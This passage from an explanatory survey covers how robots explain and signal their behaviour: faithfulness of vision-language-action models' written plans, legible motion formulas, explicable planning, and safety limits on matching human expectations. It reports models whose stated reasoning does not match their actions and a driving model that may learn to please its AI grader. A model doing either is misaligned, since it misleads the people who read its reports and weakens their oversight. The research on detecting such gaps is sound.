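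In another scene, the robot has paused because a forklift is blocking its view, and a worker offers to guide it past. The system answers that the robot can follow if the worker stays within one metre of its right side. It is unclear how this fits with unchanged limits. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues give 1.5 m as an example of a protected distance, and a guide within one metre would be inside it. The recomputation would then require a stop, unless the controller gave manual guidance priority over distance. The answer also depends on a prediction of how well the robot would sense its surroundings while following the worker. If that prediction is wrong, the controller can still stop the robot when it checks the real measurements, but only after the worker has walked up to a machine carrying a steel beam.

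Xu and colleagues have demonstrated the dialogue only in a rule-based simulation without users, so it is unknown whether workers would understand the answers or stand somewhere safer because of them. The record also covers only part of what the robot does. It shows that visibility was 0.52, but not why the perception software produced that number or why the task policy chose a route past the forklift.

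Learned policies usually contain no list of rules, so many explanation methods generate a reason afterwards. Some train a simpler copy of the policy and explain the copy, which can match the original as poorly as Oh's copy matched the pole-balancing network. Saulières distinguishes these methods from policies that people can read directly, such as sets of rules, where there is no second model that could differ from the first.

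### Robots that write out their reasoning

Some newer robots explain themselves by writing a plan in ordinary language before they move. They run on reasoning versions of vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers have found that the movements often don't match the plan, so the plan isn't a reliable guide to how the robot decides.

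*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated robot arm that moves household objects. In one case the written plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese. On familiar tasks with one of the training sets, the written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the arm's movements didn't follow them. In those failures, a person who read the plan would have understood the task but wrongly predicted what the arm was about to do.

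To close this gap, Wu and colleagues had the model generate ten sequences of movements for each step of the plan. They simulated each sequence, and a second AI model picked one whose result matched the text. The arm then completed 94–97% of familiar tasks. With a new background and camera angle it completed only 45%, though this was still over 17 percentage points more than the next-best method. The second model compared the plan with an image from the start of the task and a predicted image of the result, so it checked whether the soup would end up in the basket, but not whether the arm would swing through somebody's space on the way.

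Driving models show a similar mismatch. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a model's performance from reasoning that reflects how it chooses an action. They first compared an existing driving model with and without extra training to follow an expert's path more closely, using 200 samples. The extra training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

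They then trained their own driving models, which write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before planning a path. For each response, an AI judge checked five links: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. The table gives results for about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany that the researchers kept out of training.

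| Training | All five links consistent | Path fits justification | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert driving with written reasoning | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and consistent reasoning | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Rewarding consistency improved it greatly and made the paths only slightly less accurate, but more than a quarter of the paths still did not fit the justification. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Foutter and colleagues used the same AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to label the data behind the consistency reward and to grade the results. The driving model may partly have learned to produce responses that Gemini rates highly. On a sample of 100 responses, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending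 on the link.

The models did much worse with rare hazards. Foutter and colleagues edited dangers such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. The model with the consistency reward identified the hazard in its text and planned a suitable path in only five of them (7.6%). The paper describes this as 1.6 times the result of the strongest existing model, but that model succeeded in three scenes, and a difference of two is too small to show that one model is safer. In a scene with a cyclist, a model trained only for accurate paths produced text that called for slowing down, but in its planned path the car sped up. A passenger who read that text would have expected the car to brake. No car drove any of these paths, so the test could not show whether there would have been a collision.

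Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect agreement between text and path would not prove fidelity, because the network might compute the path in some other way and produce text that happens to fit. They describe a stricter test, which is to change the text and see whether the action changes with it. If somebody overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the planned path should turn right. They consider this test generally impractical to use directly in training, so they rewarded consistency instead. Text that reliably matches the movement would be good enough for a co-worker who only wants to know where an arm will go next. An engineer trying to remove a dangerous behaviour would need text that passes the stricter test, because correcting a reason that the network never used would leave the behaviour in place.

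## How can a robot plan its behaviour so that people understand it without being told?

A robot can choose movements and plans that make sense to people as they watch. This is useful because a worker beside a moving arm may not have time to hear or read an explanation. Researchers describe such behaviour with three terms. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the robot's goal from its movement so far. Predictability is how well an observer who already knows the goal can foresee the robot's next actions. Explicability is how closely the robot's behaviour matches what the observer expects.

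The meaning of "predictable" varies between papers. In work on single movements, it usually means that the arm takes the path people expect, which researchers who study planning for longer tasks would call "explicable". The difference matters little when there is one obvious path to a known goal, because a person who expects that path can also foresee it.

### Showing which goal the robot is heading for

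In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found that legibility and predictability can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, people expect it to move straight towards its target. But for much of the way, a straight reach looks almost the same for either bottle. If the arm swings out to the right, people can soon tell that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle, although few would have expected it to move like that.

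In a longer version of this work, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for the observer's guess. They assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently, and they measure inefficiency by a cost C, such as the length of the path. Once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability that its goal is G is

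P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp( −[ C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S) ] )

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before seeing the robot move. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. The term in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching G by the observed path, and the probability of a goal falls exponentially with that extra cost.

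In the table below, the robot is going to A, the best paths to A and B each cost 10, and the observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be going to either.

| Path so far | Cost so far | Cost left to A | Cost left to B | Extra cost if goal is A | Extra cost if goal is B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Exaggerated | 4.5 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 88% |

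The odds in favour of A are e^0.5 to 1 (about 1.6 to 1) on the direct path and e² to 1 (about 7.4 to 1) on the exaggerated path. The exaggeration raises the cost C of the whole trip from 10 to 10.5. Dragan and Srinivasa score the predictability of a complete path as exp(−C), so the exaggerated path scores about 39% lower.

To compare the legibility of complete movements, they average the probability of the true goal G* over the duration T, with more weight on the early part:

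legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

In a ten-second movement, the observer's confidence after one second counts nine times as much towards the score as their confidence after nine seconds. The planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. These adjustments produce exaggerated movements, even though nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate. If there are three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is still the direct path, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. In one simulated scene, exaggeration took the robot much closer to an obstacle than the expected path would have.

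### How much exaggeration helps

The formula works poorly for very strange paths because it assumes that the robot is going to one of the listed goals and only compares their extra costs with each other. A path with an extra cost of 4 for A and 8 for B gives A a probability of 98%, even though it makes little sense for either. A real observer might decide that the robot was broken or doing something else. If we add "neither" as a third possibility with a fixed extra cost of 3, the probability of A on this path drops to 27%, and "neither" gets 73%. On the mildly exaggerated path in the table, A would still get 82%.

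Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this by limiting the cost of the path to β, so that the planner can raise legibility only while C ≤ β. To test this, they showed 297 people videos of a simulated dot moving towards one of two goals, with a different limit for each group. People stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher for an early correct answer. Scores were best with a limit of 40 and did not fall significantly even at 320, where most people either guessed very early or waited until the end. The researchers then showed another 90 people only the first half of the movement. People were less confident about the goal with a limit of 320 than with a limit of 40, and believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal.

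An earlier experiment with 432 people found much smaller effects. It used videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the actual path matched it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the path meant to be predictable 0.8 points higher on average than the legible one. Others tried to identify the goal, and scored an average of 6.75 with the legible path and 5.73 with the predictable one. In both tests, the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

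HERB's supposedly predictable path was no closer to people's expectations than its legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB would have to keep its big hand from knocking over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The formula requires a single cost function for what the observer considers efficient, and these five people did not share one.

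Participants in these experiments watched videos, so the experiments measured what people inferred about the robot's goal and did not directly measure injuries. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable motion also improved task performance and comfort when people worked with a physical robot.

### Weighing what people expect against cost

In longer tasks, the plan that people expect may be more expensive for the robot than another plan that also works. Zhang and colleagues have the robot choose the plan π that minimises

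cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H)

Here π_H is the plan the person expects, dist measures how far the robot's plan departs from it, and the weight α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to stay closer to π_H.

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a delivery robot that can carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. Carrying both at once saves a trip, but people expect the robot to carry them separately in case the drink spills. In an example with invented numbers, a single trip has a cost of 10 and a distance of 0.6 from the expected plan, while two trips have a cost of 16 and match it exactly. If the robot minimizes cost plus α times distance, the single trip totals 10 + 0.6α, so the robot makes two trips only if α is above 10.

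The robot can't always follow the plan people expect. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that this plan may be physically impossible for the robot or far too inefficient.

### Measuring the distance between plans

Kulkarni and colleagues calculate the distance in three ways. The simplest compares the set of actions in the robot's plan, A_R, with the set in the expected plan, A_H:

action distance = 1 − |A_R ∩ A_H| / |A_R ∪ A_H|

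The action distance is 0 if both plans use the same actions and 1 if they have none in common, but it ignores the order. In one example, an autonomous car moves into the next lane in three small steps and only then switches on its indicator. People expect the indicator first. The two plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0, even though the driver behind gets no signal before the car moves.

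A second measure compares the situations that the plans produce after each step. If we describe each situation only by the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the comparison looks like this:

| Step | Car's plan | Expected plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third across, indicator off | In old lane, indicator on | 1 |
| 2 | Two thirds across, indicator off | One third across, indicator on | 1 |
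| 3 | In new lane, indicator off | Two thirds across, indicator on | 1 |
| 4 | In new lane, indicator on | In new lane, indicator on | 0 |

The average difference is 0.75, so this measure detects the late signal. The third measure compares causal links, which record how one action makes the next possible.

The researchers asked 20 licensed drivers to watch simulated plans and mark each of the car's actions as explicable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances. Their planner used this model to produce plans for 13 new driving problems, and ten people marked the actions as before. In every problem, the average score for the new plan was higher than for the most efficient plan, though seven of the new plans were less efficient. For the delivery robot, nine people looked at pictures of plans for eight problems and again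 gave the explicable plans higher scores. These plans were all less efficient than the most efficient ones because the robot had to make extra trips.

The scores depend on whether π_H matches what a particular person expects. For the car, Kulkarni and colleagues built π_H from the majority answers of 20 drivers to a questionnaire. Sixteen drivers thought the car should stay in the centre of its lane unless it was changing lanes, and four disagreed. The researchers left two of the eight questions out of the model because the drivers were almost evenly split on them. For the delivery robot, an expert supplied the expectations.

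### Learning which actions make sense to people

Zhang and colleagues avoid writing out the person's model of the robot. Instead, people label each action with the task it seems to serve, or leave it blank if they see no purpose in it. The explicability of a plan is the share of its actions that have a label:

explicability(π) = (number of labelled actions) / (number of actions)

In one example, a rover has to collect a box, store it and observe two places. It drives to the box and picks it up, and an observer labels both actions "collect". The observer expects it to store the box next, but it drives off in another direction, perhaps to observe something. Then it turns round and comes back. The observer can't see why and leaves this action blank. Three of the four actions so far have a label, so the explicability is 0.75.

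A conditional random field, a statistical model for sequences, learns from labelled plans to predict the labels for a new plan. As the planner searches, it uses these predictions to favour plans in which most actions would get a label. In six simulated trials where the planner used predicted labels to make its plans more predictable, the plans averaged about 6.5% more steps than an ordinary planner's.

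The researchers tested the explicability score with a real robot arm that built towers from heavy and light blocks. The blocks looked alike, but the heavy ones took the robot more effort to lift. In one problem, its least-effort plan was to move two light blocks onto a heavy one, although moving the heavy block would have taken fewer steps. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched videos of the least-effort plan and the explicable plan for eight problems.

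| | Cheapest plans | Explicable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people labelled as building the tower | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating for comprehensibility (out of 10) | 6.92 | 9.65 |

The ratings support using labels to measure how comprehensible a plan seems. But Zhang and colleagues chose problems where the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary work. People also labelled each action after seeing it, so they could recognise that lifting a block helped build the tower without having foreseen which block the arm would lift. A co-worker who wants to keep clear of the arm needs to know in advance which block it will lift.

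This gap between accepting a plan and foreseeing it can be large. Sreedharan and colleagues count the ways the robot could still complete its task in the person's model, and score the robot as more predictable when there are fewer. A robot that has to reach a square three columns to the right and two rows up has ten shortest routes, all equally explicable. Four routes remain if it first goes up and six if it first goes right, so going up is the more predictable first move. After a second move up, only one is left. A plan can also be predictable but inexplicable. A robot with a protruding arm may avoid a narrow passage by taking a long detour with no turnings. People can foresee the rest of the detour but may have no idea why the robot took it.

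### Comparing whole policies

A single expected plan is less useful when the results of actions are uncertain. A car that brakes on a slippery road may stop in time or slide, and the person's expectations cover both possibilities. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search*, therefore compare the probabilities of whole trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. The robot looks for the policy that maximises

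expected reward − λ · D_KL(p_R ‖ p_H)

D_KL(p_R ‖ p_H) = Σ p_R(τ) · ln[ p_R(τ) / p_H(τ) ]

where p_R(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the robot's policy and p_H(τ) is its probability in the person's expectations. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities match exactly, and λ is the weight on explicability.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a car can either brake or change lanes, and that a passenger is 90% sure it will brake. Always changing lanes gives a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, and always braking gives ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. Suppose also that changing lanes earns a reward of 10 and braking earns 8. Of these two policies, always changing lanes scores higher on the objective when λ is 0.5 (8.85 against 7.95), and always braking scores higher when λ is 2 (7.79 against 5.39).

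Neither policy is the most explicable by this measure. A car that braked 90% of the time and changed lanes otherwise would have a divergence of zero, so it would score better than one that always braked, even though the passenger could predict the car that always braked more reliably. A car therefore scores best by reproducing the passenger's uncertainty, although the passenger may be uncertain only because they don't know what the car will do.

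Gong and Zhang estimate people's expectations by showing them pairs of short clips and asking which one they expected more. A learned function gives each clip a score U, and the probability that a person picks the first clip is exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)). The function combines what people think the robot will do with what they think will result, so the robot does not have to learn the two separately.

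One test of this approach used a simulated car on a sleety road, behind another car that brakes suddenly. Fourteen people provided the training data, and 12 of them expected the car to slow down effectively despite the sleet. Eleven other people then gave each of three policies a score out of ten. The explicable policy, which braked first and then changed lanes, averaged 7.6. A policy trained only on people's expectations stayed in its lane, came dangerously close to the car in front and averaged 5.9. A policy that ignored expectations changed lanes at once and averaged 5.0. The raters may have preferred the explicable policy because it matched their expectations or because it looked safer, and a single rating can't separate these reasons.

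### When watching the robot changes what people expect

Gong and Zhang assume that people's mistaken beliefs do not easily change as they watch the robot. This is reasonable for a deep-seated bias, but observers often learn from what they see. Somebody who sees a robot fly for the first time will expect it to fly again. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore update the observer's likely beliefs after each action. Their explicability score for a plan of T actions is

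E(π) = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_M b_t(M) · P(action t is expected | M)

where M is a possible model of the robot and b_t(M) is the estimated probability that the observer holds it at step t. The robot maximises E(π) − γ · cost(π). Because γ multiplies the cost, a larger γ makes the robot care less about expectations, whereas a larger α in Zhang and colleagues' formula makes it care more.

Hanni and Zhang tested this with an imaginary taxi that collects four guests and earns more for those farther away. They told 60 people that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but traffic was heavy. Each person saw one of three schedules on a map, one pickup at a time. The table combines the published payoffs and explicability scores for three values of γ, treating payoff as negative cost.

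| Schedule | Payoff | E(π) | Total, γ = 0.001 | Total, γ = 0.01 | Total, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 5.2 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.175 | **0.383** |
| Most expected at the start | −2.4 | 0.161 | **0.159** | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Planned for changing beliefs | 4.2 | 0.143 | 0.147 | **0.185** | 0.353 |

Each schedule is best for one of these weights. The third is best only when γ is between about 0.003 and 0.02, so a designer could easily miss it by choosing a slightly different weight.

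After each pickup, participants said whether they thought traffic was light or heavy. Those who saw the most expected schedule, in which the taxi fetched all the distant guests, wrongly concluded that traffic was light, even though this schedule had the highest explicability score. The third schedule switched to nearby guests after one long trip, and people who saw it realised that traffic was heavy. The scores came from the researchers' model of the observer, and participants did not rate how expected each schedule was.

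Updating beliefs also works only if the planner's list of possible models includes the one the person holds. Hanni and Zhang build the list from facts about the robot that a person might get wrong, so four such facts give 16 possible models. But the list may not include a worker's belief that somebody is steering the robot by remote control, and the planner would then misjudge what that worker expects next.

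## Can doing what people expect make a robot less safe?

Doing what people expect can make a robot less safe when their expectations leave out a danger that the robot's own model includes. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, give the example of a robot arm that hands over a box and can put it down in either of two places. The worker expects it to use the nearer one, where it might knock over a cup, and may not notice whether the cup is full. If the cup is empty, knocking it over hardly matters, and the arm should do what the worker expects. If the cup is full, spilled water could cause an electric shock, so the arm should use the farther place.

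A planner that weighs expectations against cost can get this wrong. In the table below, the arm has a 5% chance of knocking over the cup at the near spot, and a spill costs 100 points if the cup is full. (The numbers are invented.)

| Where the arm puts the box | Return in robot's model, cup empty | Return in robot's model, cup full | Return in worker's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 10 | 5 | 10 |
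| Far | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7 |

Suppose the arm scores each spot by adding its own return to w times the return in the worker's model. With a full cup, the near spot scores 5 + 10w and the far spot scores 9.5 + 7w, so the arm chooses the near spot whenever w is above 1.5. A designer who sets w at 1.6 to make the arm a little more explicable would have no warning that this is too high.

### Setting a minimum return

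Hanni and colleagues replace the weight with a limit. As in model reconciliation, there are two MDPs with the same states and actions, the robot's own and an estimate of the human's. The robot looks for a policy π that

maximises V_H^π(s), subject to V_R^π(s) ≥ δ · V_R*(s) in every state s

V_H^π(s) is the return the policy would earn from state s if the human's model were right. V_R^π(s) is its return in the robot's model, and V_R*(s) is the highest return possible in that model. The designer chooses δ, which is above 0 and at most 1. Hanni and colleagues call a policy safe if it satisfies this condition.

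With δ at 0.9 and a full cup, the arm needs a return of at least 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. The near spot returns only 5, so the arm uses the far one however strongly the worker expects otherwise. With an empty cup, the near spot meets the condition and the arm does what the worker expects. The condition applies in every state, so a robot cannot make up for a bad decision in one situation by doing well in others. It still applies if something knocks the robot off its planned course.

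This version of explicability assumes that people expect the behaviour that would earn the most reward if their model of the robot were correct. That is a strong assumption, since five people once gave five different answers about how the robot HERB would reach for an object. A mistake in the human's model can make the behaviour less expected, but it can't make the robot break the limit, which depends only on the robot's model. A mistake in the robot's model is more serious. If its camera registers a full cup as empty, the robot will put the box at the near spot and treat this as safe.

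### Searching for a policy

Even a small task has too many policies to check one by one. Hanni and colleagues tested their method on a four-by-five grid beside a cliff. The robot earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling and one for each step. It can walk along the edge without slipping, but the human believes it might slip and that the ground near the edge is harder to cross. The robot has four actions in each of 16 states, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, policies.

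The first step, action pruning, removes any action that would break the limit even if the robot behaved perfectly afterwards, because no safe policy could include it. The remaining actions can still be unsafe in combination, so the search has to check whole policies. For example, if δ is 0.9, one detour that reduces the return by 4% is within the limit, but three on the same route reduce it by 12%, which breaks the limit.

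The exact search starts from the robot's best policy and changes one action at a time, moving towards policies with lower returns in the robot's model. It doesn't need to pass through unsafe policies, because Hanni and colleagues prove that it can reach every policy it is looking for by single changes that each stay within the limit. It keeps the Pareto set, which is the set of safe policies that no other safe policy beats. One policy beats another if it does at least as well in the human's model from every state and better from at least one.

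The greedy search also starts from the robot's best policy, but follows only one sequence of changes. It adopts a new action if the action does at least as well in the human's model and the whole policy stays within the limit. It stops when no further change meets both conditions. The table shows how much work each search did in the small cliff world, with pruning.

| δ | Policies checked by exact search | Time for exact search (minutes) | Policies in the Pareto set | Policies checked by greedy search |
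|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.93 | 7,424 | 4.3 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.90 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.85 | about 274,000 | 164.2 | 3 | 19 |

At δ = 0.90, the exact search took an hour and a half on a laptop for a grid of 20 squares, while the greedy search took less than a second. Pruning helps less as the limit gets looser. At δ = 1, it cut the exact search from 8,448 policies to 256, but at 0.90 only from about 169,000 to 149,000.

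Hanni and colleagues' proof that the greedy search always ends with a policy from the Pareto set seems to have a gap. Consider a task with two stages, each worth 50 points in the robot's model. With δ at 0.9, the robot must earn at least 90 points from the start and 45 from the second stage. Changing the action in the first stage would lower the return in the robot's model by 6 points and raise it in the human's model by 1. Changing the action in the second would lower the first return by 5 and raise the second by 10. Making both changes would leave 89 points in the robot's model, 1 below the minimum. If the search starts with the first stage, it makes the change with the small gain and can't then make the one with the large gain. It never undoes the first change, because that would lower the return in the human's model. The resulting policy respects the limit, but it is less explicable than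 changing only the second stage, which is also safe.

For larger tasks, Hanni and colleagues group similar states and require the robot to choose the same action in every state in a group. This reduced a cliff world with 301 states to ten groups. The guarantees hold only if the states in each group call for the same action. If a designer groups all the squares along an aisle, for example, the robot cannot act differently in the square beside a workbench.

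### Moving a napkin past a vase

In both the cliff world and a second simulated game, the human expected the robot to be more cautious than it needed to be. A physical demonstration more closely resembled the problem with the cup. A mobile robot called MOVO had to fetch a napkin for a user at a dining table. She expected it to put the napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water restricted its arm's movement, and the robot might knock the vase over if it reached past it. The robot's best policy was to leave the napkin next to the vase, farther from the user.

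With δ at 0.85, the robot drove its base around to get closer to the user and placed the napkin by her plate. With δ at 0.80, it first moved the vase out of the way and then did the same. In both cases, the robot changed the situation so that it could safely do what the user expected. The choice between two spots for the box doesn't include that option.

Moving the vase and driving closer to the user also carry risks. The looser limit let the robot move the vase, the object that made the task dangerous, and moving it might also tip it over. When the robot drove closer to the user, its model contained the positions of the robot, the napkin and the vase, but not the user's. The robot therefore could not have penalized a collision with her unless the designers had assigned that penalty to particular robot positions.

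Hanni and colleagues themselves wrote the human's model for these tests. Their demonstration shows that the method can produce sensible behaviour on a real robot, but they did not measure whether the user found that behaviour closer to what they expected, or count spills or contacts over repeated trials.

### Why a high return does not mean a safe robot

The limit measures safety by the robot's total return, which also includes speed and success at the task. In the small cliff world, the robot earns 94 points along the edge and 90 on the longest detour, before discounting. Hanni and colleagues suggest setting δ near 90/94, or 0.957, because a robot that falls earns much less than either amount. If a designer chose 0.97 instead, the longest detour would count as unsafe, even though it keeps the robot as far from the cliff as possible.

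A policy that can cause an accident can still count as safe if the accident is rare enough. The next table gives four invented policies for a robot whose best possible return is 100. With δ at 0.9, a policy needs an expected return of at least 90.

| Policy | Return without an accident | Chance of losing 1,000 points in an accident | Expected return | Safe by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
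| Best policy | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| Long detour around the worker | 88 | 0 | 88 | No |
| Path close to the worker | 100 | 1% | 90 | Yes |
| Faster path close to the worker | 104 | 1.4% | 90 | Yes |

The definition rules out the harmless detour but allows a path with a 1% chance of a serious accident. Over 100 trips, that path has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. The definition can allow an even higher risk on the faster path, because the time saved offsets part of the expected loss.

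If the return without an accident stays at its best value, the largest probability of an accident that passes is

p = (1 − δ) · V_R* / L

where L is the number of points lost in an accident. Raising L from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the permitted probability from 1% to 0.1%. But the designer then has to give an injury a price in the same units as a delivered box. The price also loses its force if the work becomes more valuable. If the robot earned another 900 points for every completed trip, its best return would be 1,000, and a 10% chance of the same 1,000-point accident would pass.

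When returns are positive, the robot's best policy always passes, whatever its risks. The rule fails when returns are negative. For example, when the box-handling arm faces a worker whose hands are full and who has only a 5% chance of freeing them at any moment, the arm's best choice is worth −5. With δ at 0.9, the limit would be −4.5, which no policy can reach.

Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes safety increases with return, and leave other criteria, such as how much the outcome varies, to future work. The assumption is reasonable in the cliff world, where the only possible accident reduces return more than any detour does. It is harder to defend where people work near the robot and a long delay might reduce return as much as a small chance of injury.

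### Giving safety its own limit

A later method takes safety out of the task reward. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, argue that it is difficult to design a single reward that both gets a task done and discourages harm, because the robot's behaviour can change greatly with the size of the penalty. Their robot instead looks for a policy that

maximises J_u(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ d₀ and J_C(π) ≤ d₁

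J_R is the expected total task reward, and J_C is the expected total of a separate safety cost. J_u measures how well the behaviour matches people's expectations. The designer sets the limits d₀ and d₁ independently, and can add more safety costs, each with its own limit.

For the four policies above, suppose an accident has a safety cost of 1 and the safety limit d₁ is 0.001. The path close to the worker now fails, however much time it saves, because its expected safety cost is 0.01. The long detour meets the safety limit. If it is too slow, it fails the task limit, so the designer can see that it was rejected for its speed.

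J_u comes from a learned score for expectedness, like Gong and Zhang's. Their full measure rewarded a car for being as uncertain as its passenger. Hanni and colleagues drop the terms that caused this, so if the passenger is 90% sure that the car will brake, the car scores best by always braking. The robot also no longer needs a full copy of the human's model, and it can work with continuous movements instead of a list of separate states and actions.

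Hanni and colleagues give the example of a car that has to merge onto a motorway while keeping a minimum distance from the cars in front and behind. The passenger wants to save time and expects the car to merge as soon as it can. But the car's task reward favours saving energy, so its best policy is to slow down and wait for a large gap. The compromise is to speed up and slow down until a moderate gap appears. The minimum distance prevents the car from forcing its way into a small gap, and the task limit prevents it from wasting too much energy.

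The robot learns by constrained policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the policy in small steps. At each step, the algorithm estimates how a small change would affect the expectedness score, the task reward and the safety cost. It then chooses the change that it estimates will raise the expectedness score most without breaking the limits on task reward and safety cost. The estimates can be wrong, so the policy sometimes breaks a limit, and the next step brings it back towards safety. A robot that learns near people could therefore take some unsafe actions during training.

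### What the safety limit leaves open

The limit d₁ applies to an average, which can be low even when some trips are dangerous. Suppose one trip in 20 starts with a person close to the robot. If the chance of an accident is 20% on those trips and zero on the rest, the average is 1%, so the policy meets a limit of 0.01. The earlier method required an adequate return from every state, a protection this one lacks.

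The total also discounts later costs. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step, an accident after 100 steps counts only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. If the designer scores accidents by severity, a rare disaster can also count the same as frequent small mishaps. An average cost of 2.5 could mean a cost of 2.5 on every run, or a cost of 250 on one run in 100. To cap the probability of an accident, the designer would have to count every accident as 1, regardless of its timing or severity. A shield could also check each action just before the robot takes it.

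### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

In the first simulation, an agent had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas or hitting vases. Hanni and colleagues assumed a user who considered the vases fragile but didn't know about the hazardous areas. They compared their method with one that followed only the user's expectations and one that combined expectations with the task reward. Neither alternative had a safety limit, and both sent the agent through the hazardous areas. Their method avoided those areas and kept farther from the vases than the most efficient path did, so it stayed closer to what the user expected.

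This supports the claim that matching expectations can be dangerous when people overlook a hazard. It is weaker evidence that the new method is better than other safe methods, because the two competing methods had no information about the hazards. An agent that followed only its own task reward also had a low safety cost, which Hanni and colleagues attribute to the layout of the environment. All the results are averages over three training runs.

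In a second simulation, every method had the same kind of safety limit. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and could press two buttons on the way for a small reward. The assumed user knew about the obstacles but expected the agent to press both buttons first.

| Method, all with a safety limit | Example of what the agent did |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Went straight to the goal |
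| Expectations only | Pressed both buttons, then went to the goal |
| Weighted sum of both | Pressed one button after a longer path, then circled it |
| Expectations with a minimum task reward | Pressed one button, then went to the goal |

The new method's task reward and safety cost were close to those of the task-only method, and it did part of what the user expected. The user's expectations did not conflict with safety, so the test is mainly about efficiency.

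Hanni and colleagues also used a UR5, an industrial robot arm, to pass cups to a user at a table. The user expected the arm to put a cup close to him, but a glass stood in the way. When the arm did what he expected, it knocked over the glass, which the researchers had replaced with an empty plastic bottle. The arm's most efficient policy left the cup beside the glass. With the weighted sum, the arm first picked up the glass and set it aside. With the new method, it gently pushed the glass across the table before delivering the cup.

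Pushing took fewer movements than lifting, so the new policy was more efficient. Whether it was also safer depends on how full the glass is and how smoothly it slides, and Hanni and colleagues did not report spills over repeated trials. They also designed the hazards and assumed the robot had already learned what the user expected. So neither paper tested whether the method reduces accidents when real people form their own expectations.

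### When the surprise is the danger

Both methods compare what the person expects with the dangers in the robot's model, but that model may leave out the danger of surprising someone. Zhang and colleagues proposed explicable planning partly because of this danger. If the arm takes the box to the far spot while the worker reaches towards the near one, the arm and the worker's hands may cross paths.

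Suppose, again with invented figures, that workers receive 10,000 boxes beside a full cup. At the near spot, the arm spills the water 10 times. At the far spot, it never spills the water, but workers who expected the near spot put a hand in the arm's path 30 times. If the robot's model contains only the spills, it rates the far spot as perfectly safe. A good protective stop may prevent nearly all of the 30 contacts, which would make the far spot safer. Without one, which spot is safer depends on how an electric shock compares with a blow from the arm.

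The designer could add this risk to the safety cost, but its size would depend on what the worker believes. The risk would probably fall as the worker learns, because a worker who has seen the arm avoid a full cup several times may start to expect the far spot. Until then, the arm could tell the worker that the cup is full before it moves. The planner that Hanni and Zhang built in 2021 allowed for such learning, but both of the later methods leave the human's model fixed while the robot acts.

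## Do policies that engineers can read turn out safer?

An engineer looking for a dangerous rule needs to be able to read the policy, so researchers often use decision trees. Each branching point tests a fact about the situation, and each end point, or leaf, gives an action.

The tree for the arm that hands over boxes first tests whether the arm is holding a box. If it isn't, the arm grasps one. If it is, the tree tests whether the worker's hands are free. The arm extends the box if they are and waits if they aren't. The tree has two tests and three leaves, or five nodes in all. When the worker is very slow to free their hands, the best policy is to extend the box either way, so the second test disappears and only three nodes remain. This smaller tree is more dangerous, and an engineer can find the danger only by noticing that a test is missing.

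### Turning a policy into a tree
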